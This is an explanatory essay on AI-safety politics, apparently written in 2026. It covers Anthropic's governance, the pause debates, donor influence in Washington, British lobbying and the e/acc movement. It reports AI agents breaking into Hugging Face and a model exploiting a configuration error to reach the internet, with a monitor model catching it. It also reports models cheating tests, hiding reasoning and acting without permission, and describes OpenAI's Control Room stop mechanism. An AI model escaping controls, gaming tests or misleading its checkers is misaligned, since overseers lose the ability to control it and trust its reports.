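All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build a company that put safety first. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described how they were giving up control of their board to outside experts who would gain little from the company's success. Those experts became the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

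The arrangement became more complicated when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, published in Fortune that month, describes a structure that gives ordinary public shareholders almost no say. The trustees, who may not directly own Anthropic stock, elect a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive. On almost everything else, the founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single special share held by their joint company. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

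Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing any of this voting power. Holding less equity should make them less tempted by a high share price, but keeping their votes means that only the trustees can check their power.

The trust's power has no end date, but it can still be amended. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. If that rule still applies and the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, the founders could block such a change but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

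Anthropic's structure hasn't been tested the way OpenAI's was in November 2023. If the directors elected by the trustees dismissed Amodei for moving too fast, investors couldn't outvote them, which is an improvement on OpenAI's board, which had to explain itself to Microsoft. But employees could still leave, and much of their wealth would be in shares that anyone can now sell. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price on 24 November, less than two weeks after trading began, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fall came on the same morning as an alarming report about the company's unreleased models. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the fall, but future directors will consider the possibility.

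### Who would stop first?

Both structures establish who may stop the work but not when they should. The companies have tried to address this in their safety frameworks, which are written policies that require safeguards for dangerous capabilities. In 2026, they also began to discuss stopping or slowing the work outright.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build better ones. By May, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also tested how much its models could speed up a small training program. The best result rose from about 3 times faster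 in May 2025 to 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

The models' judgement was harder to assess. Researchers at Anthropic found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in a project, and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the project had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's decision to publish the second figure suggests that it wasn't only trying to frighten people.

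For a pause to work, Favaro and Clark write, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also need to define what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They argue that this is harder than nuclear arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause along with the others if the means of checking existed. A company that paused alone would achieve much less, because it would only change who was in the lead.

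Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The comparison is slightly off, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped, and Anthropic says it would stop in that case. If Anthropic means this and its rivals feel the same way, they have a problem of trust, which inspection can solve. If some of them would secretly carry on, someone also has to punish cheating.

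Anthropic also gives up nothing under the promise until somebody builds the inspection system, which is a fair reason to be sceptical, although the company did commit to helping build one. In the same month, Amodei gave up his earlier view that the law should mainly require openness. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

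### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI soon showed that one company could stop alone, at least briefly, when it halted some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it disclosed that it had suspended reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work.

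Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 12 September Amodei had written that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

He wrote this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

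His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) adds that this might need waivers from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
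3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also defended his rejection of the six-month pause demanded in the open letter of March 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but it leaves out the other uses of time. Inspection systems and treaties don't depend on having a dangerous model to study, and Favaro and Clark had just complained that such systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

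Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should police itself. His objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the one in front.

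OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet during training. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model contacted an outside chatbot by sending messages through the system that computers use to look up web addresses. A second model, assigned to monitor the first, noticed this. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its most capable models cut off from the internet.

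During the pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its tendency to act without permission. Customers pay for persistence, so the decision probably cost the company money.

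The 2026 alarm produced its most detailed company rules at OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers have to make, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. By November its researchers needed an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how OpenAI enforces this. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service, Control Room, that the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

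A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's safety committee, so the committee won't necessarily vote on each model. OpenAI's managers still set the safety standard and judge whether a model has met it, so the strength of the rules depends on the managers' willingness to enforce them.

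On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat its tests, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

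Since the sources were anonymous, no outsider can tell how common these views are. But the views are credible, because OpenAI had already admitted that models escaped its controls, and it based its new rules on the assumption that they will try again.

Six days later Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Perhaps it is, but only Anthropic knows its original schedule.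 Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

People who feared AI helped to found and fund two of the companies now racing to build it, and some of them later left one of those companies to start a third. Yudkowsky had hoped to persuade people not to build such systems carelessly, but Altman, at least in his email to Musk, concluded from the argument that he should build one before Google did.

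The warnings plainly affected who entered the field and what they told investors and recruits. It is harder to establish whether they brought powerful AI closer. Google had the money and the researchers, Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI in any case, and computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. But OpenAI released ChatGPT when larger companies were still cautious about offering such systems to the public, and the rush that followed drew in money on a scale new to AI laboratories. The warnings probably brought the race forward by some years, but there is no way to test this.

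Amodei argues in his defence that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful builders make everyone safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still opposes stopping development entirely, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

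Some evidence supports the defence, since Altman copied the promise on evaluators within hours. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and pulling its rivals along in both, which isn't worth it if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out, in time to stop, that safe AI was impossible. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because a company whose models may deceive their testers needs to know in advance what evidence would make it stop, and Amodei's promise doesn't specify any.

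Safety researchers face the same problem in their own careers. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, described former colleagues as trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The companies can answer that somebody has to run the monitors and that a laboratory would be more dangerous without worried staff. Benton's plan to work on independent evaluations is a partial way out, though it depends on companies giving evaluators access.

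In November 2023, four OpenAI directors had full legal authority but couldn't change the company's course. Within days, more than 700 employees reversed the directors' decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave together. Researchers who resign one at a time give up most of that power. Those who stay may also lose it before long, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

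## How donors and advisers carried the arguments into government

Unlike a company, a government can make safety rules that bind everyone. But in the 2010s few officials had thought much about advanced AI, and few had staff who could explain it. Donors close to effective altruism set out to supply such staff. They made one of their largest policy grants in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

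### From a donor to a desk in Congress

Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Newspapers sometimes list Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as separate backers of the same group, which makes the group's support look broader than it is.

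Donors' money influences policy in four steps. A donor makes a grant to a think tank or fellowship programme. The organisation uses the grant to hire or train people who understand AI. Some of these people take posts in congressional offices or federal agencies. They then brief their bosses, comment on drafts and help prepare testimony. The first three steps leave public records, but the advice given in the fourth usually stays inside the office.

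In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. Its record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists Luke Muehlhauser as the investigator. Muehlhauser had been running MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, four years earlier, which makes him a direct personal link between the two organizations.

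CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Good Ventures lists a further $8 million for the centre. A third grant, of $42 million, took the total past $100 million, according to The Hoya's *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*. By then CSET had published more than 120 reports on subjects such as military AI and robotics patents, which people could work on without believing the extinction claim. The grants paid for general expertise at a centre that officials would listen to.

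The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose co-founder had worked at CSET, places such experts directly in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had provided nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

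*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings that some of the fellows worked for senators who were expected to write the law. Open Philanthropy paid for a fellow in each of the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

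The Washington Examiner later found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and at think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation. Many fellows later received offers of permanent government jobs.

The number of fellows and the sums involved are small. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow works in a government office every day at no cost to that office, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Effective altruists did not invent this method. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

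### Did a think tank's plan reach the Senate?

Politico also reported that in April 2023 a researcher at RAND, a large research organisation that often advises the US government, shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny was by then RAND's chief executive, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year.

In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Its first item was licensing. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit the companies. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

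The senators could plausibly have borrowed from the plan. It came before their framework and shares its central idea, and the donor that funded RAND was also paying for a fellow in Blumenthal's office. But this doesn't prove that they did. In May, between the plan and the framework, Altman told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The senators could have taken the idea from him, or from the way governments regulate medicines and aircraft. Their framework also covered facial recognition, children's safety and the right to sue AI companies, none of which particularly concerns the risk-focused camp.

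There is much better evidence of RAND's influence on President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an important executive action due the following week. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

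Both accounts appear in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz was then accusing the administration of using AI's risks as an excuse for censorship, though two years later he would sound alarmed about AI himself. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if RAND was already helping with the order in September, the official may have recommended things he knew the White House was planning.

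But even by its own account, RAND gave officials recommendations for the order while they were writing it. Outsiders can rarely establish that much about a think tank's influence. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Some critics say the donors stood to make money from the policies. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. At about the same time, Matheny left CSET for the White House, where he recruited Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague. Buchanan became one of the main architects of limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. The Washington Examiner traced these connections in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), partly from documents it obtained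 under the Freedom of Information Act.

The same documents weaken part of the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donor did not ultimately pay him. Anthropic's support for the export limits also came after Buchanan had worked on them. That support shows that the company liked the policy, but it does not show that officials designed it for the company. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

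Matheny's position looked more awkward, because he ran RAND while serving as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, although Cruz's letter still listed him as a trustee nine months later. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This answers much of the objection that he stood to profit personally, though it came four years after he invested.

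A different charge is that the donors bought attention for their beliefs. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and gives hosts full control over fellows' work. A source close to the institute added that fellows' opinions vary widely. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

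Donors can influence what an office works on without giving orders, so Horizon's reply is a good answer only to people who think it gives its fellows orders. An overworked office that receives a free expert on chips will probably do more about chips, whatever the expert thinks. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks may have wanted such a bill anyway, since many Republicans are hostile to China for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

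### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, the technology entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build something they did not know how to control, with hardly any government oversight. In June, the UK government appointed him to lead its new AI taskforce. The taskforce was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce so that its chair could make decisions quickly, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

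*Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a summary on LessWrong, traces the taskforce to a government white paper published in March, before Hogarth's essay appeared. The government committed £100 million to it in April. The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job, but other people were also pressing the argument on ministers. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and within a week all three had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

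The campaign group The Citizens objected to the organisers' business ties. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), it warned that private interests might sway the taskforce and noted that some taskforce members were effective altruists. Its dossier *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit, was on leave from an investment company whose backers included two of DeepMind's founders.

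The government answered that Hogarth had agreed to sell his holdings in companies building such models. Clifford's ties were a good reason for him to declare his interests, but they alone can't show that he would have organised the summit differently without them.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, Sunak gave a speech about AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, he added that in the most unlikely and extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". The declaration that followed had 29 signatories, including the European Union.

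Leading companies also agreed to let governments see new models early, though Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, found few details of how this would work. Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", Kinnard (2023) reported from Bletchley in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

The summit disappointed people who wanted opposite things from it. One sentence about losing control was too little for those who consider it the main danger and too much for those who consider it a fantasy. Before the summit, the LessWrong summary had complained that the British plans barely mentioned existential risk. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* also quotes Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought the plans were mainly about existential risk and that the idea had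 no basis in reality.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" but credited Sunak with trying to lead. After the summit, the institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* called the event a brief success that few voters would notice.

The terms also changed meaning as politicians took them up. Cruz's letter quotes Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, discussing AI's "existential threats" at the summit. Her example was that false information could make it hard for citizens to know what is fact. That is a serious worry, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant something different by "existential."

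The most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, with Hogarth still its chair and the job of testing new models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He directed it towards national security and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

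The institute's new remit thus includes less of what AI ethics researchers wanted, but still most of what the risk-focused camp wanted. The institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task, behaviour that may become harder to detect as models become more capable.

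### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asks lawmakers for a meeting, tells them that AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to say so in public. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

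Most of the lawmakers knew very little about AI. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, and had mostly used tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Many lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask basic questions. One assured ControlAI that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop it. But when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was reinstated within days.

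García Martínez learned to begin with the 2023 statement on extinction and the list of people who had signed it, including Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. If she began by saying that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she had no standing as an expert. After showing the list, she explained why the signatories were worried. Her explanation followed a LessWrong post in which Yudkowsky advises people to start from what the listener already knows and to go back further than seems necessary.

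This is a sensible way to use a 45-minute meeting, and politicians rely on experts for most technical questions. But it lets a lawmaker support the campaign because of who is on the list, without examining whether AI systems would seek power. Some of the people on it also have interests of their own. When lawmakers suggested that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors, García Martínez called it a fair concern but answered that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had issued the same warning, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

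She judged success by what parliamentarians did, since in Britain they are usually polite to visitors whether or not they are persuaded. One in three of those she met publicly supported a statement that acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced AI. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

ControlAI (2026) later reported more than 110 British supporters and a success rate of about one in two. The improvement could have come from practice, repeated requests or more alarming news. Both rates leave out lawmakers who never agreed to a meeting, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. It had fewer than 15 staff during the previous year. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee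 each, the combined total rose from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months.

ControlAI says that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff, MIRI's chief executive and other campaigners testified. One British supporter went beyond signing and proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment described superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight". These events are easy to verify, but ControlAI's claim to have caused them is harder to check, although the witness list in Canada makes it believable.

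Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, argued publicly for a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he mentions ControlAI among the organisations calling for a prohibition, but also cites the head of MI5, the *International AI Safety Report* and a warning from the AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". García Martínez likewise quotes Kyle, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs".

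Campaigners who once had to defend the idea themselves could now quote the government. Some of this agreement is circular, because officials and campaigners have been reading the same experts. But the institute also runs its own tests on the models, so its warnings add evidence that another signature on an open letter would not.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as Mondaq quotes it. This definition puts the old fear of an uncontrollable machine into language that a security official would recognise. But nobody may know whether a system fits the definition until it has been built and tested. The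 bill tries to deal with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government called the bill the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without the government's help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November.

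ControlAI has tried the same approach in Washington, where it says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Its chief, Andrea Miotti, wrote in September 2026 that it had shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the draft would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar may have read the draft, but the bill they announced that month goes much further and would also pause advanced AI more generally.

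## How the accelerationists of Twitter gained influence in Washington

While donors close to effective altruism were paying for experts to work in congressional offices, the accelerationists had no think tank, no fellows and not much of a policy programme. Their movement began in May 2022 with a few anonymous Twitter accounts. By January 2025, people who shared its main demand were running AI policy in the White House, though few of them had reached those jobs through the movement.

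### A joke with a theory behind it

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) in May 2022. The name was a dig at effective altruism. That same month, Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors published a newsletter. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement in The New Atlantis, reports that he later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Several users asked what e/acc was supposed to be, and Timnit Gebru called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

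E/acc spread through memes and profile tags. Supporters put "e/acc" in their display names and called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The movement caught the attention of Marc Andreessen, Y Combinator head Garry Tan, and the investor Jim O'Neill. Technologists who were tired of warnings about AI could see from the tags that others felt the same way, though a tag is poor evidence of what people believed because it takes seconds to add and commits nobody to anything. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

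The musician Grimes warned the founders of e/acc in March 2023 that they were scaring people at non-profits into pushing for regulation. "Powerful people are watching this," she said. By December at least one cabinet member had heard of the movement. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference that month that its attitude was too dangerous for AI.

The same month, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice comparison by a university forensics laboratory supported the identification. By then Verdon was running Extropic, a start-up designing chips for AI, so he stood to gain from faster development.

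### The argument from thermodynamics

The founders took their physics from Jeremy England, who in 2013 published a result about things that copy themselves, such as bacteria. In units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1, it says:

ln(g/δ) ≤ Δs + Δq/T

Here g is the rate at which the thing makes copies, and δ is the rate at which copies fall back into their ingredients. Δq is the heat released in making a copy, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and Δs is the change in the thing's internal entropy, roughly its disorder. Anything that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart therefore usually has to give off heat.

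E/acc's founders extended this into an account of all history. They claimed that matter keeps organising itself into whatever best captures and uses up energy: first cells, then animals, then markets and eventually artificial minds. In their view, capitalism speeds up this process because companies that find better uses for energy grow. They measured progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy, and urged people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping the process along.

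Much of the case for e/acc does not depend on the physics. If AI could cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths. If nobody can plan a complex economy from the centre, many competing AI systems may be safer than a few licensed by a government. Licensing would also give a great deal of power to whoever controls it. The founders did not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord, another of the four, called alignment research valuable "reliability engineering". These views are reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

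The argument is weakest where it moves from what nature tends to do to what people should do. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. Epidemics spread naturally too, and doctors fight them. The physics also doesn't show that nature has this tendency. Jeremy England's inequality sets a minimum on the heat that growth must release, but it doesn't follow that whatever releases more heat will grow more.

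A supporter could defend e/acc as a prediction that societies which reject growth will lose to those that don't, and that only values favouring growth will therefore last. That may be true, but the risk-focused camp fears something similar. Steve Omohundro also predicted in 2008 that systems with more resources will do better. An AI that turned the planet into paperclips would use an enormous amount of energy. The founders of e/acc would presumably object, since they wanted consciousness to spread through the universe, but their thermodynamic argument gives no reason to favour conscious things over paperclips.

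### Andreessen's version

Andreessen restated the case in two essays in 2023. "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June, describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and makes no argument from thermodynamics. It calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Andreessen borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He wrote that AI had Baptists too, and that its bootleggers were chief executives who wanted regulators to keep out their competitors. He dismissed most of the usual fears about AI, but said he feared that China would get ahead.

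"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October, is closer to e/acc. In it, Andreessen named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among his enemies and wrote that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder", a line quoted in The Bulwark's *Why Tech Titans Love Trump and Hate ‘Introspection’*.

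Andreessen kept e/acc's faith in markets, its enthusiasm for using more energy and its moral charge that delay kills. He dropped its appeals to the will of the universe and its founders' relaxed attitude to machines that might replace people, insisting instead that technology and markets together were the most pro-human force there is.

Andreessen added competition with China and the interests of start-ups to the accelerationist argument. Both made it more useful in Washington, where most politicians wanted to beat China but few would defend an appeal to the will of the universe. The concern for start-ups also suited his business, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in them. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that he had sat for years on the board of Meta, a very large company. Still, the argument about start-ups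 has some force whoever makes it, since the cost of a compliance department is a much greater burden for a company with ten employees than for Meta.

Andreessen's changes had a drawback that became apparent only in 2026. Verdon expected AI to become enormously powerful and wanted that to happen soon. Andreessen's case for leaving AI alone relied much more on the idea that it was a tool like any other.

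### Into the White House

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced in July 2024 that they were backing Donald Trump for president. On their podcast they complained that Biden would not meet them, and described a three-hour dinner with Trump ten days earlier. They read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed" it with Trump.

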